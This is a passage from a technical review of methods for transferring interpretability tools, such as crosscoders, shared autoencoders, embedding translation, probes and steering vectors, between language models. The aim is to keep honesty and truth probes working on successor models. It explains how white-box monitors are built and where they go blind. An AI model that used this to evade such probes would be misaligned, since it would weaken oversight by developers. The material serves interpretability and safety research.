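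They also identify a problem called latent decoupling. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, whose direction has length 1 in each model, at a penalty of 1 + 1. It can also use two features, one only in the base model and one only in the chat model. The reconstruction and the penalty are the same, so training doesn't favour the shared feature over two features that each look exclusive to one model.

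To see how often this happens, they trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features. For each one, they calculated how well its contribution to the chat model also fitted the base model's vectors. A truly chat-only feature shouldn't fit them at all, but many of the 3,176 fitted about as well as shared features did. They also found pairs of features, one base-only and one chat-only, whose directions were identical.

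Replacing the penalty with a TopK rule across a batch of texts (BatchTopK) largely solved both problems, because a duplicate feature now takes up one of the k places for active features. The features that then appeared specific to the chat model included several for refusing requests and one for false information, which a developer would want to find again in a successor. But TopK autoencoders were also the less stable kind across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's tests, so it would be wise to train more than one crosscoder before relying on the result.

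### Llama compared with Qwen

A base model and its chat version are still nearly the same network. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published the first crosscoder comparison between different architectures, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They mainly compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The two models split text into tokens differently, so they cut the text into short stretches that ended at the same point for both. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of vectors from the models' middle layers.

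They also redesigned the crosscoder to have one block of features for Llama only, one for Qwen only, and one for both. A feature in the Llama block has a Qwen direction of exactly zero, whatever the data. In simulations where they knew the right answer, this version recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive to one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken fixed the size of the exclusive blocks at 5 per cent of the dictionary before training, and chose 1 and 3 per cent in other runs. These figures therefore don't measure how much the two models differ. The same crosscoder trained on two identical copies of Llama would still have 5 per cent of its features in the exclusive blocks.

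The block of features exclusive to Qwen contained one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and criticism of Chinese lending as a "debt trap". The block exclusive to Llama contained a feature for American exceptionalism.

They tested these features by steering. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they added the party feature's direction and gave a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Over 30 prompts, the party feature and the exceptionalism feature each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other, according to ratings by Claude Opus 4.1.

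To check that the features were exclusive to one model, they fitted a linear map between the models without using the crosscoder. They used the map to carry each feature's direction into the other model, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the resulting behaviour was. The political features received the maximum score for exclusivity. This is decent evidence, though a poorly fitted map would give the same result for a feature that does have a counterpart in the other model.

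Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that an exclusive feature shows that a representation, not a concept, is exclusive to one model. Llama may encode what the Chinese Communist Party wants people to believe, but it doesn't seem to have a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's and affects its answers in the same way.

The Qwen feature matters for honest reports because it influences whether the model gives the more truthful answer that it is evidently able to give. Llama has no counterpart to this feature, so a developer who had studied honesty in Llama and then switched to Qwen would have no old direction to translate. Even if Llama's probes translated perfectly, the developer could still miss the mechanism that most needed attention.

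The method can find such features, but not reliably. The broad party feature appeared with all three random seeds, while the exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese features each appeared with two of the three. Most features in the exclusive blocks did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore propose the method as a first screening, followed by other tests.

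A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3, also revealed a feature the researchers hadn't been looking for. It was exclusive to the OpenAI model and controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers turned this feature up, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The shared block can be used to transfer concepts between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a steering vector for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) that they had found in Llama by other means. No feature in the dictionary matched it closely; the highest cosine similarity was 0.38. They picked the shared features nearest to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions, giving closer features more weight. Adding the result to Qwen produced much the same sycophantic behaviour as in Llama. The evidence consists mainly of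 sample answers, but it shows that a dictionary can help to translate a concept even when none of its features closely matches that concept.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Differences in architecture are common between successive models. One example is the move from a dense network, which uses all its weights for every token, to a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a small model of each kind from scratch, with five layers and the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Their best crosscoder accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in the two models' vectors. It sorted the features as follows:

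| Type of feature | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense model only | 3,226 | 14% |
| Mixture of experts only | 910 | 4% |

These proportions were not fixed in advance, unlike the 5 per cent in the comparison of Llama and Qwen, but they depend on the settings. "Shared" here means a Δ between 0.3 and 0.7, a much wider band than Minder and colleagues used. Chaudhari and colleagues also designated some features as shared from the start and gave them the same direction in both models. They found no clear gaps between the three groups.

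For the other shared features, the cosine similarity between the two directions was often well below 1, and sometimes close to −1. When an ordinary crosscoder found many shared features with similarities near zero, Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But cosine similarity means little between networks trained separately, because each has its own coordinates. The toy truth probe's weights in the old model and its successor, (2, −1) and (1, 2), have a cosine similarity of 0, although the translation was perfect.

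For the same reason, requiring a feature to have the same direction in both models is strange here, though it makes more sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy. This may partly explain why settings from earlier work on fine-tuning didn't carry over to this pair. Nobody has yet checked what the features in the three groups mean, so the counts are best read as a rough description of one crosscoder.

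### One dictionary for several models

A developer who releases models regularly would prefer not to train and label a new dictionary for each one. One option is to transfer a finished autoencoder to the next model through a fitted map. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a dictionary that is shared by several models from the start and to which later models can be added.

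They trained it on four base models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder into the dictionary and decoder out of it. For half of the training, the active features are the 128 with the largest sums of scaled activations across the models. For the other half, they are selected using only one randomly chosen model's activations, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. Each model's activations must also reconstruct the other models' vectors.

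The shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variation in the models' vectors on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate autoencoders. For all twelve ordered pairs of models, one model's feature activations reconstructed the other's vectors better than an affine map fitted directly between the two. When each model's 128 active features were selected separately, all four models had about 59 in common for a typical token.

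Some of this agreement is a product of the training, which rewards it explicitly. A better test is to freeze the dictionary and attach a model that had no part in making it. Only the new model's encoder, decoder and offsets change. The training needs text but no labels, and the targets are the features that the original models select. This table compares the variation explained after attachment with that of an autoencoder trained specifically for the new model:

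| Model attached | Relation to the original models | Share of its own autoencoder's result |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four in turn | Left out of the original training | 98% on average |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Newer, with a partly different architecture | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Further-trained copy of one of them | 101% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | From another company | 101% |

These results are among the most encouraging for reusing work on an old model. Ognev and colleagues also tried a simpler method that aligns the new model with an old one through a linear map. It reached only 67 per cent for Qwen3.5, but the activations it produced correlated with the old models' at 0.76, against 0.78 for the full method. The linear map may therefore lose much less than one would expect from the 67 per cent when it is used to read a known concept, as a probe does.

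Ognev and colleagues have tested only small models. They trained the dictionary on English educational text, though the measures of agreement hardly changed on Wikipedia articles outside its training data. Their main results come from one layer about 85 per cent of the way through each network, and the same procedure at a middle layer gave different results for reconstructing one model's vectors from another's. The reconstructions also omit roughly a fifth of the variation. The missing part could easily include something as small as a truth direction, and nobody has tested whether the dictionary preserves one.

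Good descriptions of features carried over fairly well between models. Ognev and colleagues scored how clearly a description identified the texts on which a feature was active. They used one description per feature for all four models, and about 11 per cent of the combinations of feature and model reached a clarity of 0.9 out of 1, compared with 4 to 10 per cent for separate autoencoders. Descriptions that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models.

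Clarity scores had a correlation of about 0.9 between models, but scores for a feature's effect on the model's output had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.48. Some features that detect particular tokens had no steering effect. A developer who inherits a feature with a good description can therefore expect it to be active on similar texts in the new model, but would have to steer the new model with it to find out whether it still influences the answers.

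## Translating text embeddings without matched examples

The comparisons of features between language models all ran the same text through both models. Translating between two models is harder when no text has passed through both. A method can succeed only if the two representations are so similar in shape that there is just one good way to align them.

Most work on this problem uses text embeddings. An embedding model, or encoder, turns a whole passage into one vector, and search systems use these vectors to find passages with similar content. Like other networks, each encoder has its own coordinates.

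### Describing an item by its anchors

An earlier method avoids the coordinates altogether. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a fixed set of items, called anchors, and describe every other item by its similarity to each of them. With anchors a₁, …, aₖ, the relative representation of x is the list

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ)),

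where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors in the same model.

In a toy example with three anchors, the second model's vectors are the first model's vectors rotated 90 degrees and doubled in length.

| Text | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1: football report | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Anchor 2: recipe | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Anchor 3: tax form | (−4, 3) | (−6, −8) |
| Guide to food at football grounds | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) |

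The guide's vectors in the two models look unrelated, but its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8, 0) in both. A classifier trained on relative representations from the first model will work on those from the second, with no trained layer between the models.

This works because the second model preserves every angle. If it had multiplied the second number of each vector by ten, the guide's list would be (0.07, 1.00, 0.98), even though an affine map could undo the stretch. Shifting the vectors also changes the cosines, so Moschella and colleagues rely on the usual normalisation inside networks to keep the vectors centred.

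Using too few anchors can also lose information. A direction at right angles to all the anchors affects the cosines only through the vector's length, so a classifier can't read it properly. A truth direction could be lost this way. In tests on images, Moschella and colleagues saw the biggest losses with the one network whose vectors had more entries than there were anchors.

They also trained text classifiers on relative representations from one transformer and then fed them those of another. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy out of 100:

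| Task | Same encoder | Another encoder | Another encoder, ordinary vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88 | 76 | 21 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 97 | 80 | 7 |
| Positive or negative review | 85 | 72 | 50 |
| Star rating of a review | 49 | 33 | 19 |

Changing the encoder causes considerable losses, but most of the ability remains without further training. The method still needs some matched examples, because both encoders must process the anchors.

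### How vec2vec learns a translation

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the need for matched examples. They were motivated by a security problem in which an attacker steals a database of vectors but has neither the original texts nor the encoder that produced the vectors. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker does have. It relies on a strong form of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that the structure shared by different encoders' embeddings is regular enough for a network to learn the translation without pairs.

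Each encoder has an input adapter A, which converts its vectors to a shared format, and an output adapter B, which converts them back. Between the adapters is a backbone T that handles vectors from both encoders. All of these parts are small neural networks, so the translation doesn't have to be affine. They combine as follows:

- from encoder 1 to encoder 2: F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁
- from encoder 2 to encoder 1: F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂
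- from encoder 1 back to itself: R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁, and likewise R₂

vec2vec is trained on a million passages for each encoder, with no passage in both sets. The data therefore contain no target for the translation of any particular vector, so vec2vec relies on indirect losses.

The adversarial loss comes from additional networks, called discriminators, that learn to distinguish translated vectors from the target encoder's real ones. The translator learns to produce vectors that they can't distinguish. Other discriminators do the same in the shared format. This pushes the translated vectors as a group towards the right distribution, but doesn't determine which vector each passage is given. If football reports and recipes were equally common and equally spread out, a translator could swap them without any discriminator detecting the swap.

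The cycle-consistency loss translates a vector to the other space and back, and measures how far it ends up from its starting point. For encoder 1, it is the average of

‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².

This stops the translator from merging different passages, since it couldn't separate them again when translating back. It doesn't prevent the swap, because F₂ can swap football and recipes back. A related reconstruction loss requires R₁ and R₂ to return each vector to where it started.

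The last loss penalises translations that change the similarities between passages, so it can rule out the swap. If tax forms are closer to recipes than to football reports in both encoders, a translation that swapped recipes with football reports would put tax forms closer to football reports.

All of these components seem necessary. For one pair of encoders, vec2vec matched 91 per cent of passages correctly, but it matched almost none when Jha and colleagues removed the similarity loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the shared format.

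### Where vec2vec works and where it fails

For the test, Jha and colleagues encoded new passages with both models, translated one set, and checked whether each translated vector's closest neighbour among 8,192 real vectors came from the same passage. These are some of the results:

| Translation | Average cosine with the true vector | Correct matches | Correct without translating |
|---|---|---|---|
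| E5 to GTE | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0% |
| GTR to GTE | 0.87 | 93% | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 0% |
| CLIP to Granite | 0.74 | 72% | – |
| Granite to CLIP | 0.78 | 35% | – |
| GTE to CLIP | 0.62 | 0% | – |

Over all 20 ordered pairs of the five text encoders, the cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and the share of correct matches from 82 to 100 per cent. (The introduction to the paper mentions a cosine of 0.96, which doesn't appear in these results.)

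Six of the 20 pairs don't really test translation. They combine E5, GTE and Stella, which all use the older language model BERT as their backbone, and their vectors match at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. Presumably these models have kept much of BERT's coordinate system, as further-trained copies would. Vec2vec's results on the other 14 pairs are more impressive, with at least 82 per cent of matches correct.

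The cosines can mislead, because an encoder's vectors often share a large common component, so even a wrong answer can have a high cosine with the right one. From Granite to GTE, the best of several standard matching algorithms reached a cosine of 0.85 but found almost none of the right partners, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and found 95 per cent.

Training was also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues trained translators from 15 random starting points, 14 reached 80 per cent accuracy for a related pair of encoders, but only 3 did for an unrelated pair. Their main results use the best of several starts. They also tried one encoder based on Qwen3 that is 37 times the size of GTE. Accuracy was 92 per cent from GTE to Qwen and 88 per cent in the other direction, but with only 1,024 candidates. Training took 20 days on a single processor.

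The most worrying result for a developer is that a translator can be nearly perfect on ordinary text but almost useless on specialised text. The translators were trained on search queries and Wikipedia passages. They mostly worked on tweets, but on medical records the accuracy from Granite to GTE fell from 95 to 8 per cent, and between GTR and E5 it was 1 per cent in both directions.

### A linear map in ten minutes

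Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gets similar or better results without adversarial training. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract each encoder's average vector and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters. Pair up the clusters so that the similarities between cluster centres agree as well as possible across the two encoders. Repeat this 30 times, because any one attempt may go wrong.
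3. Use the paired centres as anchors. Give every vector a relative representation, and match each vector from the first encoder with the average of its 50 closest counterparts from the second.
4. Fit a rotation or reflection to these rough pairs. Then translate the vectors, find their new nearest neighbours, fit again and blend the result with the previous map, many times over.

The second step replaces the matched anchors that relative representations needed, and it can do so by comparing distances between cluster centres. For example, if two encoders each have three centres at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from each other, only one way of pairing the centres preserves those distances. If all three distances were equal, all six possible pairings would preserve them.

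Mini-vec2vec needed 60,000 passages, including those for testing, and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Mini-vec2vec's accuracy was between 96 and 100 per cent on all 20 encoder pairs. From E5 to GTR, it scored 96 per cent, compared with vec2vec's 82. For these encoders, a nearly rigid rotation is enough to translate the vectors once they are centred and scaled, which is encouraging for linear probes.

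Dar tested the same five encoders on only one dataset, though, and compared the results with vec2vec's published figures rather than rerunning it. The test did not include medical records or CLIP. For GTR and GTE, the method often settled on a poor solution until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30, and a few runs still ended at about 90 per cent.

A translated vector can also identify its passage without closely matching the true vector. With the average vector removed, the final translations had cosines of 0.49 to 0.71 with the true vectors. At a cosine of 0.5, a quarter of the true vector's squared length lies along the translated one. That is more than enough to pick one passage out of 8,192, but it may be too little to read a property that accounts for 2 per cent of the variation.

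### When shape determines the translation

Later work clarifies when this approach should succeed. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove that if two models assign the same distances to the data, the translation is unique exactly when the data have no symmetry. A symmetry here is a rearrangement that moves some points but preserves every distance and the overall distribution. They also show that a tiny change to the distribution can break any symmetry, so perfect symmetry should be rare.

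The condition on distances is more demanding. Straight-line distances agree only if one model's space is a rigid motion of the other's. According to Syrota and colleagues, the recent successes mostly involve encoders trained with contrastive losses. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, found that even contrastive text encoders agree well only on short distances, and that their long distances are almost uncorrelated. Encoders trained in other ways agreed significantly less.

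Results outside text encoders are mixed. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) stitched together pairs of identical image networks using a rotation found without matched images. The stitched networks reached 72.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.5 per cent when the rotation was fitted to 1,024 matched images. However, more complex spaces often still needed matched examples as anchors.

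Translation between images and text is much less accurate. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, found that vec2vec generally performed close to chance on this task and that mini-vec2vec did clearly better. With their own method, an average of about 15 per cent of the candidates were closer than the true match, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This fits the earlier finding that vision and language models share broad categories more than fine detail.

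Symmetry is a particular danger for a truth probe. Recall the toy model that represents four sentences about capital cities, with a third number that is positive for true sentences. Reversing the sign of the first and third numbers has this effect:

| Sentence | Vector | After the reversal | Lands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 2, 0.5) | (−3, 2, −0.5) | Lima is in France |
| Paris is in Peru | (3, −2, −0.5) | (−3, −2, 0.5) | Lima is in Peru |
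| Lima is in Peru | (−3, −2, 0.5) | (3, −2, −0.5) | Paris is in Peru |
| Lima is in France | (−3, 2, −0.5) | (3, 2, 0.5) | Paris is in France |

The reversal keeps all the distances and produces the same four points, so no method that uses shape alone can rule it out. But it swaps true and false, so a truth probe carried through it would be wrong about every sentence. Real text is less symmetrical, but when truth accounts for very little of the variation, getting its sign wrong still barely changes the fit. Running just one of these sentences through both models would show whether true and false had been swapped.

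### What this adds for a developer

Successful translation without matched pairs is stronger evidence that two embedding spaces share a structure than a good fit to matched pairs. A flexible map fitted to matched vectors may only have learned those matches, but vec2vec and mini-vec2vec have no correct matches to learn from. When their translations match the right passage among thousands, the information must come from the shape of the two sets of vectors.

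However, a developer replacing one model with another can run both on the same inputs and fit a map directly to the paired activations. Even a few pairs help a great deal. Chen and colleagues needed only 15 to recover over 90 per cent of the links between two encoders' vectors in one collection. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) likewise uses exact pairs wherever encoders can process the same inputs, and searches without pairs only to connect images with text. Unpaired translation would matter to a developer if the old model and the source texts were lost and only the model's vectors survived.

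It is also unclear how far the results apply to the representations that a developer would probe, such as a language model's residual stream, because none of the vec2vec or mini-vec2vec experiments translated one. Contrastive training explicitly rewards an encoder for placing related passages together, so it's less surprising that different encoders arrange passages similarly. A residual stream is instead trained to help predict the next token.

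The tests of meaning are similarly limited, because they depend on what a passage is about and not on whether it is true. Jha and colleagues checked whether translated vectors could still be used to identify the topic of a tweet or the diseases in a medical record. For topics, the first guess was right 24 to 38 per cent of the time, about as often as with untranslated vectors. For diseases, one of the top ten guesses was right in 9 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the encoders, compared with 76 to 100 per cent without translation.

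The matching test has the same limitation because it doesn't include a false version of each passage. A translation could lose the difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" and still match nearly every passage correctly, as long as the collection contained only one of the two. Adding the false versions would improve the test, but it would still only show whether the vectors distinguish true text from false. These experiments can't test honesty, because an embedding model makes no statements of its own.

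## Carrying probes and steering vectors from a small model to a larger one

Work on transferring probes and steering vectors deals with the residual streams of language models, unlike the embedding experiments. In this work, the published experiments closest to a change of generation use two sizes of model from the same family, trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

A probe may work without a map on a further-trained copy of the model it was trained on. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat version and a version trained on another model's reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but on the main set of prompts the probes' AUROC (the chance that a probe scores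 a random positive example above a random negative one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

Copying a probe directly between models that were trained separately doesn't work. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have vectors of the same width and the same number of layers, so a probe for one will run on the other. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes copied this way averaged an AUROC of 0.48 on trivia tasks, no better than guessing, compared with 0.97 on their own model. Both models contained the information the probes needed, but in different coordinates. Describing each text by its similarity to 300 anchors raised the copied probes' AUROC to 0.94.

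### One map up and one map down

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the residual streams of three pairs of models: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each pair has two maps, one from the small model to the large one and one back:

- up(x) = Ux + u
- down(y) = Dy + d

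Here x is the small model's vector for a token and y is the large model's vector for the same token. Training minimises the sum of four squared errors, each averaged over the entries of the vector:

‖up(x) − y‖² + ‖down(y) − x‖² + α‖down(up(x)) − x‖² + α‖up(down(y)) − y‖².

The first two terms are reconstruction terms, which push each translated vector toward the one the other model would have produced. The terms weighted by α are inversion terms, which push the two maps to undo each other. A vector from the small model can in principle be recovered exactly after being mapped up and back down, but a vector from the large model generally can't survive the reverse trip intact, because the small model's space has fewer dimensions. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and settled on 1.

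The fitting data were ordinary, unlabeled web pages. For each layer of the small model, the researchers picked the layer of the large model whose vectors correlated best with that layer's vectors. For Gemma, this paired layer 20 of the small model with layer 33 of the large one.

This is direct matching, so the maps can't hack the receiving model in the way that task-trained stitches can. To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran the early layers of one model, translated the result, and used the later layers of the other to predict the next token. The table gives the loss, which is the average negative log probability of the actual next token. The percentages compare it with the normal loss of the model that supplied the later layers.

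| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small feeds large | Large feeds small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) | 2.81 (+1%) |
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+5%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

Percentages of a logarithm are hard to interpret. For Gemma, the rise from 2.36 to 3.28 means the geometric mean probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.5, which is a lot.

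Chen and colleagues think the weaker model limits the result. This fits GPT-2, where the combination does almost exactly as well as the small model alone. It can't fully explain the other two pairs, where the combination does clearly worse than the small model. In those pairs, the affine map must be losing something or producing vectors that the large model's later layers can't use properly.

The narrower width doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the 9B model's own vectors pass through the 2B model's width and back, the loss rises by only 13 per cent. This test slightly understates the effect of width, because the inversion terms train the maps for exactly this round trip. The maps could learn to store information in parts of the smaller space that the 2B model hardly uses.

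Even within one model family, a translated vector may not be good enough to compute with. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes an attempt to pass Pythia 160M's intermediate state to Pythia 410M on questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models share a tokenizer and architecture type, and the injection strength ranged from a slight addition to full replacement.

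A developer who wants to use old probes on a new model needs the downward map, from the larger model to the smaller one, where the losses are smaller (8 to 17 per cent). Reading a concept with a probe is also less demanding than continuing the computation, because the map has to preserve only one direction.

### Why probes and steering vectors follow different rules

A probe's weights and a steering vector must be translated differently, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. This is because the weights are used to measure an activation's position, while the steering vector is added to the activation to move it.

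A steering vector v moves the small model's representation from x to x + v. As the first toy example showed, an affine map carries such a vector by its matrix alone, because the shift cancels:

up(x + v) − up(x) = U(x + v) + u − (Ux + u) = Uv.

The steering vector for the large model is therefore Uv.

Now take a probe with weights w and offset c, which gives a small-model vector x the score w·x + c. To score a vector y from the large model, the developer first has to bring it down:

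w·(Dy + d) + c = (Dᵀw)·y + (w·d + c).

The right-hand side is a linear probe for the large model. Its weights are Dᵀw, where Dᵀ is the transpose of D, and its offset is w·d + c. So the forward map carries a steering vector to the large model, while the transpose of the reverse map carries a probe's weights.

Both rules would have given the same answer for the first toy successor, which was a quarter turn and a shift of the old model, because the reverse of a rotation is its transpose and so Dᵀ equals U. The rules give different answers once the map stretches anything. Suppose a successor multiplies the second number by ten, so that "Paris is in France" moves from (3, 1) to (3, 10). The old truth probe had weights (2, −1) and an offset of −3, which gave this sentence a score of 2. The probe rule gives weights of (2, −0.1) and the same score. Treating the probe as a steering vector would give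 weights of (2, −10) and a score of −97, which would classify the sentence as false.

The two rules also explain why the inversion terms are useful. Adding v changes the probe's score by w·v in the old model and by (Dᵀw)·(Uv) = w·(DUv) in the new one. These changes are equal if DU is the identity, so maps that undo each other preserve the effect of each steering vector on each probe.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the same two rules but fit each map separately. They also give a reason to keep both probes and steering vectors even within a single model. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close as the best probe to the difference between the average positive and average negative examples. A good probe also accounts for how much the examples vary within each class, which can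 tilt it away from that difference.

### A dimension the old probe can't read

Suppose the old model represents each claim with two numbers and its successor uses three. The successor represents an old vector (x, y) as (4 − y, x, z), where z is new. For simple facts, z is 0. For claims about whether a program is free of flaws, z is 2 if the claim is true and −2 if it is false. The old model lacks this concept, so it represents both true and false claims about programs as (2, 1), which its truth probe scores at 0, a probability of one half.

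The downward map is (a, b, c) → (b, 4 − a). As a matrix and a shift, this is

D = [0 1 0; −1 0 0], d = (0, 4),

with a semicolon between the rows. The probe rule turns the old weights (2, −1) into (1, 2, 0) and the old offset into 2 × 0 − 1 × 4 − 3 = −7. The table compares this transferred probe with one that also has a weight of 2 on the third number.

| Claim | Successor | Mapped down | Transferred probe | With a third weight |
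|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Paris is in Peru | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 2) | −3 | −3 |
| Program A has no flaw (true) | (3, 2, 2) | (2, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Program B has no flaw (false) | (3, 2, −2) | (2, 1) | 0 | −4 |

The transferred probe is perfect on the facts about Paris but can do no better than chance on the programs, although the successor clearly distinguishes them. Retraining the probe in the old model wouldn't help, because the third component of Dᵀw is zero for every w. If the upward map fills in the average value of z, which is 0, every transferred steering vector also has a zero third component and can't push the successor towards either representation of the program.

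With real models, the directions a carried-up probe can't detect needn't line up with particular entries. Any linear map D from a wider space to a narrower one sends some nonzero direction n to zero, so (Dᵀw)·n = w·(Dn) = 0. Gemma 2 2B has vectors of 2,304 numbers and the 9B model has vectors of 3,584, so there are at least 1,280 independent directions that no probe carried up from the small model can detect.

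Any single linear probe ignores nearly all directions, so the map can discard some without harm. Discarding them is a problem if the successor uses those directions to represent some of its new knowledge about what is true. Equal widths wouldn't remove the problem, since the old model could still lack the concept.

Chen and colleagues ran into the same limit when they transferred whole sparse autoencoders. They map the large model's vector down, apply the small model's autoencoder, and map the reconstruction up. With the earlier notation, where W is the encoder and W′ the decoder, the result is

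ŷ = UW′σ(WDy + Wd + b) + u,

which is just another autoencoder, with encoder WD and decoder UW′. (A decoder offset, if there is one, goes up with the rest.) Each feature's detecting direction has followed the probe rule and its writing direction the steering rule. However many features the dictionary has, they can detect and write only within a subspace that has no more dimensions than the small model.

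Without further training, the transferred autoencoders performed poorly. Unexplained variation rose from 21 per cent in Gemma 2 2B to 42 per cent in the 9B model, and from 17 to 52 per cent for the Pythia pair. Chen and colleagues suggest that the subspace limit partly explains this.

The transferred weights were much more useful as a starting point. In the Pythia experiments, an autoencoder that started from them needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to explain about 90 per cent of the variation than one that started from random weights. This comparison includes fitting the maps, which took about 1 per cent of the computation of a full autoencoder run. It doesn't include training the small model's autoencoder, which the developer must already have. For small dictionaries, the reduction wasn't worth the effort.

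An autoencoder can learn directions outside the old subspace through further training on unlabelled text. A probe needs labelled examples to learn its missing weights, and the developer may not have them for a hidden flaw.

### Where a good average hides a failure

Chen and colleagues transferred probes for eight binary classification tasks from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M. Without retraining, ordinary probes from the smaller model were about as accurate on the larger model as probes trained on it.

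They also built probes from a handful of autoencoder features. These did much better than randomly chosen features on most tasks, but performed poorly on those involving programming code and human languages. Once they retrained the probes on the same transferred features, accuracy almost matched that of the large model's own autoencoder. The features had evidently kept the information for those two subjects, but the old probe weights no longer decoded it correctly.

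The steering experiment gives a more detailed picture. For each of 20 European languages, the researchers took the difference between a Gemma model's average vector for that language and its average vector for English. They then steered the model with it on 163 English prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. These are the percentages of responses in the target language for some of them:

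| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all 20 languages, vectors from the 2B model made the 9B model respond in the target language 22 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the 9B model's own vectors, though few individual languages were close to these averages.

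Oddly, the transferred vector works far better than the native one for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. The researchers probably estimated these native vectors poorly or added them at the wrong strength. The weak native results also distort their summary score, which divides the transferred result by the native one and caps the ratio at 1. The score counts French as a perfect transfer and Latvian as a complete failure, even though the 9B model's own Latvian vector also had no effect.

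Each model has a direction that switches it to Greek more than 80 per cent of the time, so both have the concept in a usable form. The map still fails to carry that concept from the small model to the larger one. Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which they fitted the maps. When little of the fitting data is Greek, a map can get Greek wrong with almost no increase in its average error.

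The same explanation may apply to the weaker results they got when transferring vectors for following formatting instructions. They computed those vectors at the end of a chat prompt, next to formatting tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText. For honesty, the obvious remedy is to fit the map on text that contains many relevant true and false claims, including subtle ones.

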